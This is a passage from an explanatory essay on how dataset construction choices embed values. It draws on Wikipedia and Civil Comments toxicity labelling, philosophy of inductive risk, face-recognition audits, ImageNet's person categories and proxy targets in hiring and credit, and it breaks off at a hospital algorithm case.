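# How training and evaluation data encode social values, and what fairness requires when data define good outcomes

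## How datasets are made and used

In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A dataset is a collection of these examples. It may hold photographs, medical records, job applications or sentences, and each example usually comes with a label, the answer the program should learn to reproduce, such as "cat", "repaid the loan" or "abusive". Some labels come from records that an institution kept for its own purposes. Others come from annotators, people who are usually paid to look at examples and pick answers. Often, another machine learning model now labels the examples instead.

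Training data are the examples from which a model, the fitted program that training produces, learns. Evaluation data are examples that developers keep out of training so they can test the model on new material. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) compares training data to a student's study guide and testing data to the final exam. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring rule, on which different teams can compare their models.

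Scholars disagree about how far the makers of datasets write social values into them. The disagreement concerns decisions that each look small and technical, and a single dataset can illustrate most of them. The example used here comes from Wikipedia, whose editors argue on "talk pages" attached to each article and user. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, and at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, wanted to find the personal attacks in those arguments. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes their method and, often, the alternatives they rejected. Civil Comments, a larger dataset that Jigsaw labelled soon afterwards, shows another approach where the paper leaves a gap.

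### From a policy to labelled comments

Making a dataset starts with a task, which *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) defines as a kind of input, a kind of output and an expected mapping between them. Here the input is a comment and the output is "attack" or "not an attack". Personal attacks were a natural choice because Wikipedia already had a written policy against them, but other researchers were building detectors for hate speech, harassment or cyberbullying, and each of those would have picked out different comments. For Civil Comments, Jigsaw chose toxicity, which *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation".

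Toxicity in this sense is a construct, something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. A dataset can only hold a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. In Civil Comments the proxy is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, and the data contain no record of anybody leaving a conversation. The target variable is the outcome developers build the system to predict, which in practice is the proxy. Other proxies were available, including civility labels from commenters in the Civil Comments archive and administrators' warnings and blocks on Wikipedia. Wulczyn and colleagues later estimated that fewer than a fifth of attacks on Wikipedia drew a warning or block within a week, so a dataset built on those records would have marked most attacks as acceptable.

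The Wikipedia team rebuilt the comments from the talk pages' edit histories rather than downloading the current pages, because editors tend to delete attacks quickly. After removing messages from bots and templates, they had 63 million comments written between 2004 and 2015. They sent a random sample of 37,611 to annotators and found that only 0.9% were attacks, or about 340 comments, which is very few to learn from. So they added 78,126 comments by users whom administrators had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. This gave the team many more examples, but nearly all of the attacks now came from people whom administrators had already caught, and the attacks that administrators tend to miss may look different.

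The comments in the Civil Comments dataset were chosen largely because they were available. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, they come from about 50 English-language news sites that used the same commenting plugin between 2015 and 2017. The plugin's makers released the archive when they shut down.

Dataset makers next choose categories and write instructions. The Wikipedia annotators read a comment and answered whether it contained a personal attack or harassment, with separate boxes for attacks on the recipient, attacks on a third party, quoted attacks and other kinds. The team had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which annotators agreed most. They could instead have kept the wording closest to Wikipedia's policy, or the one that experienced editors preferred. High agreement shows that people read a question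 the same way, but it doesn't show that the question is the right one to ask.

Small differences in the wording of a definition can change which comments count as toxic. Jigsaw's work with Wikimedia grew into Perspective API, a free service that returns a toxicity score for any short text. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the service's public definition of toxicity with its instructions for annotators. The public definition requires a comment to be rude or disrespectful and also likely to make people leave the discussion, while the instructions required only one of the two. What annotators see also matters. Those who labelled Civil Comments did not see the comment to which each one replied, but annotators of a later set of about 10,000 comments did.

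Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Newer moderation models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy along with the text. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the policy therefore now chooses the definition.

The Wikipedia team recruited annotators through Crowdflower, a platform for small paid online tasks. Candidates had to pass a ten-question test written by the researchers, who removed anyone whose accuracy on test questions fell below 70%, roughly the worst 2%. The researchers knew little about the 4,053 people who remained, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's own community might see an attack differently.

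Later projects recruited in other ways, this time for comments from the Civil Comments archive. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) put 25,500 of them through a new round of rating to study the effect of who the rater is. The raters, as *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes them, came from an LGBTQ pool, an African-American pool and a control group from the general US population. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, went for depth: seven people, hired through a staffing agency, who helped to refine the definitions and met weekly to talk through hard cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with one another by about 0.25 more, on average, than workers in an earlier crowd job. Some of that gain may simply reflect the meetings, since people who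 discuss their answers tend to converge whether or not they are right. (Disagreement between annotators is a large subject in itself.)

At least ten people judged each Wikipedia comment. The usual way to combine their answers into one label is a majority vote. The alternative is to keep the proportion, so that a comment that seven of ten annotators call an attack is labelled 0.7 instead of 1. Civil Comments stores the proportion, but users of the data often apply a threshold to turn it back into a yes-or-no label. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) counts every comment that scores 0.5 or higher as toxic, including "Who would read a book by a woman", which scored 0.83. Paullada and colleagues report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure, different thresholds for annotator agreement produced vastly different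 datasets.

### From labels to behaviour

Before training, the developers divide the data. The Wikipedia team split theirs at random, with three parts for training, one for comparing designs during development and one for the final test. A random split can put one comment from an argument in the training set and another in the test set, which makes the test easier than real use. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks that includes a version of Civil Comments, therefore keeps all the comments on an article in the same set.

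Training itself is repetitive. The model reads a comment and gives a probability that it is an attack, a formula measures how far this lies from the label, and the software nudges the model's internal numbers in whatever direction shrinks the gap. It does this over and over, across the whole training set. Wulczyn and colleagues used the standard formula, called cross-entropy:

H(y, ŷ) = −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

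Here y is the label, ŷ is the model's output, and the sum runs over the two possible answers. If the label is the vote share, a comment that seven of ten annotators called an attack is labelled 0.7. The penalty is 1.19 if the model gives the comment a probability of 0.2, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 at 0.7, where training stops pushing the output up or down. Had the team used the majority vote, the label would be 1, and training would keep pushing the output from 0.7 towards 1. The way the team counts votes therefore affects how confidently the finished system labels a comment as an attack.

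Developers usually train several models and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. The Wikipedia team compared eight designs by how reliably each ranked attacks above other comments and how closely its ranking followed the share of annotators who considered a comment an attack. The same design scored best on both measures. It was a small neural network that took sequences of characters as input and learned from those annotator shares.

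In *WILDS*, a model trained in the ordinary way on Civil Comments was right 92.2% of the time on average. The benchmark also sorts comments into 16 overlapping groups, according to which of eight identities they mention and whether they are toxic, and the same model was right only 56.0% of the time in its worst group. A second model, trained with more weight on toxic comments, was right 89.8% of the time on average and 69.2% of the time in its worst group. A team choosing between them would therefore keep the first model if it judged by average accuracy, but not if it judged by accuracy in the worst group.

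The last choice is the score above which a comment counts as an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, where the model produces as many false alarms as missed attacks. At that threshold, 37% of the comments it flagged were not attacks according to the annotators, and it missed 37% of the attacks. This suited the researchers, who wanted to count attacks, because the two kinds of error cancel out in the total. A site that deletes flagged comments automatically would probably want a higher threshold, while one that sends them to a human moderator would probably want a lower one.

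Decisions like these can have far-reaching effects. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*. Hartmann and colleagues also found that developers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and then to grade the models' output.

### Three meanings of "bias"

People who call a dataset biased may mean different things. One is that the sample misrepresents a population. For example, attacks make up 11.7% of the labelled Wikipedia comments but about 0.9% of talk-page comments in general. The team over-represented attacks on purpose, and returned to the random sample to set their threshold. Often the misrepresentation is unintended, as in the face datasets that Paullada and colleagues describe, which badly under-represent people with darker skin.

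Data can also accurately record an injustice. Annotators labelled 8% of all comments in the Civil Comments dataset toxic, but 28% of the roughly 11,000 that mention homosexuality. If people on news sites really did abuse gay people that often, the figure is correct and the problem is the abuse itself. It is hard to tell from the dataset alone how much of the gap is real. Borkan and colleagues name annotators' prejudices and the selection of comments for labelling as other possible sources of skew. But they observe that the groups for which the models most overrate toxicity are ones that people often attack online, so some of the gap is probably real.

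Bias in the remaining sense is a departure from a moral standard, so finding it requires a standard. Suppose the standard is that a harmless comment should have the same chance of getting through moderation whichever group it mentions. The models whose results *WILDS* reports by group are biased by that standard, because they wrongly flagged about 28% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people and about 7% of those that mention Christians. Someone who cared only about catching abuse would look at the toxic comments instead. The same models caught 80% of those that mention Black people and 69% of those that mention Christians.

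Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. A perfectly representative sample of news-site comments would still contain abuse of gay people at its true rate, and a model trained on it could still learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. Jigsaw deliberately made Perspective's training data less like real conversation by adding harmless comments containing such words, so that the words no longer appeared disproportionately in toxic comments.

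Borkan and colleagues tested the old and new versions of the model. On simple made-up sentences, the old version ranked a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" below a toxic sentence about something else only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The new version did so 91% of the time. Results on real comments of all lengths changed much less. Moral standards can also conflict. On the same Civil Comments data, *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) found that giving some groups more weight in training made the ranking of comments fairer between groups, but widened the differences between groups in how far the model's stated confidence could be trusted.

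### Marking harm and setting a target

The Wikipedia classifier is an example of harm detection, in which developers use data to mark what a system should block, remove or avoid. A comment that is not an attack passes, and the labels don't record whether it was good.

Data can also set a positive target, a standard of what is good that developers use to select, train or score a system. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues had annotators label 11,973 comments from Civil Comments for reasoning, curiosity, respect and compassion, as well as two hostile qualities, alienation and moral outrage. Curiosity, for instance, meant trying to clarify something or asking a follow-up question to understand a person or topic better. A news site could use a model trained on those labels to move curious comments to the top of the page. Developers apply the same idea to whole answers when they use reward models to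 help train chatbots.

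## The argument that no dataset is neutral

Another team working from the same Wikipedia talk pages could have asked annotators a different question, drawn a different sample or counted the votes in another way. Many scholars conclude from examples like this that no dataset is neutral. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who makes a dataset has to make choices that the facts do not settle.
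2. People make those choices by considering what the dataset is for and which errors would be worse.
3. The choices affect how well the finished system serves different people.
4. Datasets therefore carry values.

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum made an early version of this argument about computer systems in general. One of their examples was the reservation software that American Airlines and United supplied to travel agents. The software had to list flights in some order, agents mostly booked from the first screen, and the ordering rules tended to favour the airlines that owned the software. Friedman and Nissenbaum traced bias to existing social attitudes, technical constraints, and mismatches between a system and the people who use it. They called a system biased only if it discriminated both systematically and unfairly, so an arbitrary ordering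 that hurt no airline in particular would not have counted.

The slogan "no dataset is neutral" can mean several things. In its weak form, it means only that the choices behind a dataset reflect somebody's values. Often people mean something stronger, that these choices systematically favour some groups over others. The slogan can also suggest that no dataset is more accurate than another, since each one just records its makers' outlook.

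The four steps above support the weak claim. The claim about groups needs evidence about particular datasets, because a choice can affect people differently without putting any one group at an overall disadvantage. The claim about accuracy does not follow, because data that depend on choices can still be wrong, as when a map-maker chooses to show a river and puts it in the wrong place.

### Deciding which errors matter

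Dataset makers have to make choices, but it is less obvious that values have to guide those choices, since good technique might be enough. The best argument that values have to guide them comes from the philosophy of science, particularly Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) ("qua" means "in the role of").

Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People should want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

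Rudner was writing about hypotheses, and Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended his argument to data, using studies of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published the results of feeding dioxin to rats for two years, and the slides of the female rats' livers became central to American regulation. Pathologists classified those slides at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed on how to classify some of the slides, so they voted, and described four votes out of seven as a consensus. The new count made dioxin look less dangerous, and the state of Maine relaxed its rules.

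A little arithmetic shows where the values come in. Suppose a pathologist thinks a slide shows a tumour with probability p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which here means needless regulation, and M the cost of a miss, which means more people exposed to a carcinogen. Recording a tumour has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and recording healthy tissue has an expected cost of pM. The pathologist should therefore record a tumour whenever

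p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 0.1, and many borderline slides are labelled as tumours. Nothing visible under the microscope determines how bad each error is. An annotator deciding whether a borderline comment is a personal attack also has to weigh the two errors without finding the answer in the comment, although annotators are rarely told what will happen to the comments they label.

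Douglas did not think this lets scientists see what they want to see. Scientists may use values to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence. To guard against wishful seeing, researchers usually hide from pathologists which animals received the chemical. This could not fully work here because the two higher doses had damaged the livers in ways the pathologists could recognise.

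According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. They should report how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis and leave weighing the consequences to whoever acts on that probability. A general law has so many applications that no scientist could account for the consequences of all of them.

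Applied to datasets, this becomes the objection that values enter when people use the data, not when they make it. The objection has some force. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) reports that systems built on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, have helped to map refugee settlements and to identify military targets. ImageNet's makers could hardly have weighed the consequences of errors in both uses. Civil Comments also roughly follows Jeffrey's recommendation, since it provides vote shares and lets users choose the threshold.

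Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a hypothesis as having a probability of 0.7 means accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is 0.7, so the problem returns. This seems too quick, since people can be 70% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. The dispute continues. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but repairs it for scientists who advise governments. Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, defends Jeffrey.

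Douglas's better answer is that users receive the number only after other people have made choices it does not reveal. A regulator who reads a table of tumour rates cannot tell how the pathologists treated borderline slides. Similarly, a toxicity score of 0.7 depends on who the annotators were, what they were asked and whether they could see the comment being answered. Publishing vote shares is worth doing because it leaves one judgment to the user, but the maker still decides the wording, the sampling and the recruitment.

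The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Isaac Levi's reply that scientists follow the standards of their profession, such as the convention of rejecting a hypothesis at the 5% significance level. These standards leave individual scientists no room to apply their own ethics. Majority voting among annotators is a similar convention. But somebody had to set the standard, so Levi's reply shows only that a profession may make the judgment instead of an individual.

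### What dataset makers write down

If these judgments are unavoidable, the papers that introduce datasets should state them. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) looked for them in computer vision, the field that trains machines to interpret images. They collected 487 datasets and selected 113: the 13 most cited, plus a random 100 spread across datasets of faces, bodies and everything else. They then read the 114 papers that described these datasets, published between 1994 and 2020, and recorded 95 features of each.

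"Do Datasets Have Politics?" concludes that computer vision puts efficiency before care. Of the 63 papers it reviewed that used human annotators, four reported whether the annotators were paid. Of the 100 datasets that contained people, five mentioned review by an ethics board. One team wanted photographs of faces before and after plastic surgery, found that people were reluctant to share them, and collected such photographs from the web instead.

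Authors in the field also put universality before context, preferring huge general collections to ones designed for a particular place or job. One team called its age-estimation system "universal" because its training images came from the internet. A dataset made to help fisheries recognise live fish was an exception.

Scheuerman and colleagues' other two trade-offs are impartiality over positionality (being open about the standpoint from which one works) and model work over data work. Authors often promised to keep human bias out, but only five papers gave any demographic information about annotators. The makers of PASCAL VOC, a well-known set of photographs, called it "unbiased" because the photographers had not been thinking about computer vision. On the second trade-off, 97 of the 114 papers also introduced a new algorithm, and 46 of the 69 web addresses that papers gave for their data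 still worked.

The counts are more reliable than the interpretation, although one team member did most of the coding, and the team cross-checked samples of one another's work without calculating a measure of agreement. Scheuerman and colleagues also acknowledge that computer vision researchers might describe their own values differently. The weakest step is inferring values from what a paper leaves out. An author who does not mention annotators' pay may not care about it, or may have omitted it because of an eight-page limit and reviewers who wanted to read about the algorithm. Scheuerman and colleagues accept that institutions create much of this pressure, which would mean the values belong more to the field than to the author.

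*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in machine-learning research as a whole. The study covered 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers read the main argumentative parts of each paper sentence by sentence, marked every quality presented as desirable, and identified 59 such values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation to new data in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None of the papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons, 68% did not connect the work to any need in society, and 98% did not mention that it might do harm.

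The last figure describes papers from before 2020, when NeurIPS began to require statements about social impact. The marking also involved judgment. Pairs of readers agreed on 87% of their decisions about sentences, but they agreed only moderately about which values a paper contained, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Birhane and colleagues also observed that the papers nearly always measured performance as average accuracy, with every example counting equally. This matters more for datasets than the percentages do, because a group with few examples in the test data has little effect on the score. The ordinary Civil Comments model could therefore score well on average while doing so badly on its worst group.

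Some dataset makers do name a value but leave it vague. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse. "Diverse" could refer to weather, clothing, ethnicity or verbs. Only 52.9% of the dataset papers explicitly explained why the data needed to be diverse, and 74.8% did not discuss the limitations of their method. Some assumed that a bigger dataset must be more diverse. One Twitter dataset described as diverse covered six English-speaking countries, none of them in Africa or Asia, partly because its makers needed local annotators.

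Zhao and colleagues want dataset makers to treat diversity as a construct, which means defining it for the task, choosing an observable measure of it, and checking whether the data have it. This advice makes sense only if some datasets really are more diverse than others once diversity is defined. Researchers can therefore call datasets "value-laden" without believing that all datasets are equally accurate, and Zhao and colleagues plainly do not believe that.

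All of this evidence comes from documents, so it shows what authors chose to report and how they justified it. That is good support for the weak claim that choices reflect values, but it cannot show who gained or lost. The quality of a dataset's documentation does not establish whether the dataset works equally well for everyone. Finding out requires testing systems on people from different groups.

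### Proteins, faces and kinds of people

The argument looks least convincing for data about nature. The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of experimentally determined protein structures. Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The labels are the positions of atoms. Two laboratories that study the same protein under the same conditions should find the same positions, within measurement error, even if their politics differ.

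Building and using the archive still involved choices. Biologists mostly study proteins that interest them or their funders, such as possible drug targets, and that they can study with the available methods. Proteins embedded in cell membranes make up around a quarter of human proteins but only a few per cent of the archive, because they are hard to crystallise. Anyone who trains a model on the archive also has to decide how blurred a structure can be before they exclude it. If the model does worse on neglected proteins, people whose diseases involve those proteins may wait longer for a drug.

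So values affect which proteins are in the archive but barely affect the labels. This is consistent with Douglas's argument, which applies only where mistakes have consequences beyond science. John Dupré, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goes a little further and suggests that many scientific statements are free of values only because their truth makes no practical difference to anyone. Protein structures do make a practical difference, to drug design among other things, but an atom's position does not depend on how much anyone wants the drug. We can therefore infer very little about whether to trust the archive from the fact that it is not neutral.

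Face data are different, because the choice of whom to include can directly affect the people left out. The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one prominent face dataset and 86% of another. They then assembled a more balanced test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guess a person's gender. Error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

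This is good evidence that a benchmark can hide a failure, since a product can do well on a test set of mostly light-skinned people and badly on many of its users. It is weaker evidence that training data caused the failure, because the companies had not published their training data. Building the test set also involved choices. Scheuerman and colleagues credit Buolamwini and Gebru with having a dermatologist provide the reference labels for skin type and with acknowledging that their two gender categories do not fit everyone.

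The gap narrowed quickly for the companies they had named. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1% and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Amazon, which the first study had not tested, had an error rate of 31.4%. Public embarrassment probably contributed to the difference, so the gap depended partly on the companies' choices.

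Demographic gaps have lasted longer in recognising a particular person than in guessing gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 recognition algorithms in 2019 and found that many mistook one person for another 10 to 100 times as often in some demographic groups as in others. False matches were generally most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces, but several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces. This fits the idea that the choice of training data matters, although developers in different countries may also differ in other ways. The institute detected no demographic gap in false matches for some of the algorithms that search a whole database.

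In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported on tests of the system that British police used to search their national database of faces. At one setting, the system wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police leaders had raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the gap, then lowered it again after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with no statistically significant bias.

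The British case partly supports Jeffrey's reply. The police, not the people who collected the training faces, made the value judgment to accept more false matches in return for more leads. But the police could choose only among the trade-offs that the software offered. If the software had separated all faces equally well, they would not have had to choose between getting more leads and avoiding false matches that mostly affected Black and Asian people.

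Some people object that data only record an unequal world, which is true of some datasets but not others. It is wrong about the face datasets that *Gender Shades* examined, because they contained mostly light-skinned faces and most people in the world are not light-skinned. Those datasets reflected whose photographs were easy to get. But if most chief executives are men, a collection of pictures in which most chief executives are men is accurate, and it did not create the inequality.

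The maker of a dataset still has to decide what it is for. A historian who wants to know who ran companies in 2010 needs the real proportions. A developer who wants software to recognise chief executives may prefer equal numbers of women and men, so that the software does not treat being male as a clue that someone is a chief executive. Both datasets can be accurate for their purpose.

Better coverage can also have drawbacks. *Lines of Sight* describes a dispute from 2020, when a model that sharpens blurred photographs was turning people white. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training data. Gebru replied that fixing such systems takes more than better data collection. IBM, for example, had tried to make face data more diverse by taking millions of photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them. This made the data more representative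 but ignored those people's wishes, and counting who is represented cannot settle whether that trade-off was acceptable.

When a dataset sorts people into categories, the labels themselves can be value judgements. ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton had built to organise English words by meaning. They searched the web for pictures of each noun, then paid online workers to check that the pictures matched. The first version, completed in 2009, had 14 million images in 20,000 categories. This procedure works well for nouns like "red fox", but ImageNet's makers also applied it to WordNet's nouns for people, which include insults and racial slurs. In *Excavating AI* (2019), Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen found a picture of a child in sunglasses under a category that included "failure" and "loser".

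Crawford and Paglen also released ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied these categories to photographs visitors uploaded. It labelled one *Guardian* journalist with an ethnic slur. A photograph does not show whether somebody is a "loser", so whoever assigns the label has to make that judgement, and adding more pictures of "losers", or pictures from more countries, would not have helped.

A dataset can make a doubtful task look sensible. Paullada and colleagues describe a model trained on dating-site photographs to predict sexual orientation. It seemed to work, but a later audit found that it was picking up stereotypical choices in grooming and self-presentation. The labels implied that sexual orientation could be read from a face, and the model's good score seemed to confirm it.

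Most of ImageNet's categories for people are now gone. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), by Kaiyu Yang and colleagues, including some of ImageNet's creators, describes the changes. Graduate students judged 1,593 of the original 2,832 categories to be offensive or potentially so, and the team removed the roughly 600,000 images in them. Online workers then rated how easily each remaining category could be pictured, and only 158 passed. The harm from the old categories is hard to measure. The ImageNet competition, which did most to shape the field, used 1,000 categories, and only three of those were kinds of people. But as Hanna and colleagues point out, other widely used datasets took their categories from WordNet, as ImageNet did, and researchers at MIT withdrew one of these, Tiny Images.

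The repair also required value judgments, and a different group of students might have drawn the line elsewhere. But the shorter list is better for reasons that have little to do with politics. A photograph can show that someone is a scuba diver but not that someone is a failure, so a dataset without the label "failure" contains fewer false or unsupported claims about the people in it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that no dataset is more accurate than another.

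## When the recorded outcome is not the outcome that matters

The makers and users of a spam filter roughly agree on what it should catch before anyone builds it, even though people argue about borderline cases. Creditworthiness is different because, as *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) argued, it is partly a product of how lenders have arranged borrowing and repayment. A farmer who can repay a loan after each harvest, but not every month, is a bad risk on a monthly schedule and perhaps a good one on a yearly schedule.

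The term "good employee" is even less precise. The pathologists who classified rat livers disagreed about particular slides, but they were all looking for tumours. Two managers can disagree about a job candidate because they want different things from an employee, and looking more closely at the candidate would not resolve that disagreement. But an employer has to pick one target variable to train a model. Barocas and Selbst told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) that data mining only estimates a quality that somebody has already subjectively defined as "good".

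### Three definitions of a good employee

Suppose a shop has six applicants for two jobs, and its models can predict three things about each of them. The figures are invented.

| Applicant | Sales per year | Months before leaving | Manager's rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £310,000 | 14 | 3.4 |
| Ben | £290,000 | 11 | 4.1 |
| Chloe | £240,000 | 41 | 3.2 |
| Dev | £205,000 | 38 | 3.9 |
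| Ella | £220,000 | 20 | 4.7 |
| Femi | £250,000 | 24 | 4.5 |

If a good employee is one who sells a lot, the shop should hire Ana and Ben. If a good employee is one who stays, it should hire Chloe and Dev, and if it's one whom managers rate highly, Ella and Femi. Even if all the predictions were perfectly accurate, the shop would still have to choose among these definitions. That is partly a business decision, since sales per year matter more if the shop can easily replace people who leave, and tenure matters more if training is expensive. But the choice also affects who gets a job, which makes it a question of fairness.

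Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give three reasons why predicting one outcome can disadvantage a group more than predicting another. The simplest is that the outcome is unevenly distributed across groups. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but left it out of its model because American neighbourhoods are often racially segregated. Employers may also measure the outcome less accurately for some groups, as when managers underrate disabled staff who work as well as everyone else. Finally, the outcome may be harder to predict for some groups. If a shop has employed few older people, its records contain little information about which older applicants will sell well.

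Better measurement cannot fix every bad target. Passi and Barocas describe "financial-aid leveraging", in which American universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university might then split a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four discounts for richer students, who will pay the rest of the fees. The model may correctly predict who will enrol, but critics of the practice object to the university's goal, and more accurate enrolment records would not address their objection.

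Often nobody deliberately chooses a target. For six months in 2017, one of the two researchers worked on the data science team of a large American company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. A manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The team decided that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their financing decisions. So the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, and the team came to define a good lead as someone with a score above 500.

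Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The project failed because the models could barely separate people with scores just above 500 from those just below. If it had worked, dealers would probably have heard less about applicants with scores of 480, including some they would have financed. Nobody on the team had argued that those applicants deserved less help. This was one project at one company, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in other projects there.

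### How to test a proxy

Social scientists have long had methods for measuring things they cannot observe, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these methods to computer systems. The main step is to distinguish the construct from the proxy and then test the assumptions that connect them. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives a similar result when nothing has changed, and valid if it captures the construct. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid.

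Some systems do not even measure reliably. Many American school districts have estimated how good teachers are from changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, who had taught for 26 years, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

In Britain, the Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window. If an employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, the system could treat the claimant as earning £2,000 a month and cut the benefit. Jacobs and Wallach suggest checking whether the calculated income changes when the window starts on a different day, which could have caught this problem.

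Validity takes more work to establish. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds. For each kind, the table gives a question to ask about a dataset that uses managers' ratings to label good employees.

| Kind of validity | Question about the ratings |
|---|---|
| Face | Do they look plausible to people who know the work? |
| Content | Do they cover everything that makes someone good at the job, and nothing else? |
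| Convergent | Do they agree with other measures that people have good reason to trust? |
| Discriminant | Do they also vary with things that should not matter, such as sharing the manager's hobbies? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that managers did not use, such as whether old colleagues want to work with the person again? |
| Hypothesis | Do they fit well-supported beliefs about the job, such as that new staff improve with practice? |
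| Consequential | How do people behave, and who gains or loses, once the company hires by them? |

Measures can agree with each other and still be wrong. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree well with other scores based on arrests. But arrests include innocent people and miss offenders who are never caught, so all of these scores could be wrong in the same way.

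These tests also require people to agree on what the construct means. They can show that ratings poorly measure how well someone serves customers, but not whether a shop should value service over sales. Jacobs and Wallach accept that when people understand a construct differently, their disagreement is about values, and they ask developers to state which understanding they have adopted. They treat most of their examples, including teacher effectiveness, as relatively uncontested. Teacher effectiveness seems more contested than that, since some parents want high marks from a school and others want curious children.

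*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' answers, where the grade is a proxy for quality. But construct validity has received limited attention in the evaluation of AI, according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026).

Ordinary testing cannot replace these checks, because developers usually test a model on data labelled in the same way as the training data. A model that reproduces an error in the labels is then scored as correct. Engineers often call such labels "ground truth", but Paullada and colleagues prefer "target labels" because the labels are not always true.

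### Health spending in place of health need

The best-documented example of a bad proxy comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex health problems extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who should get them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

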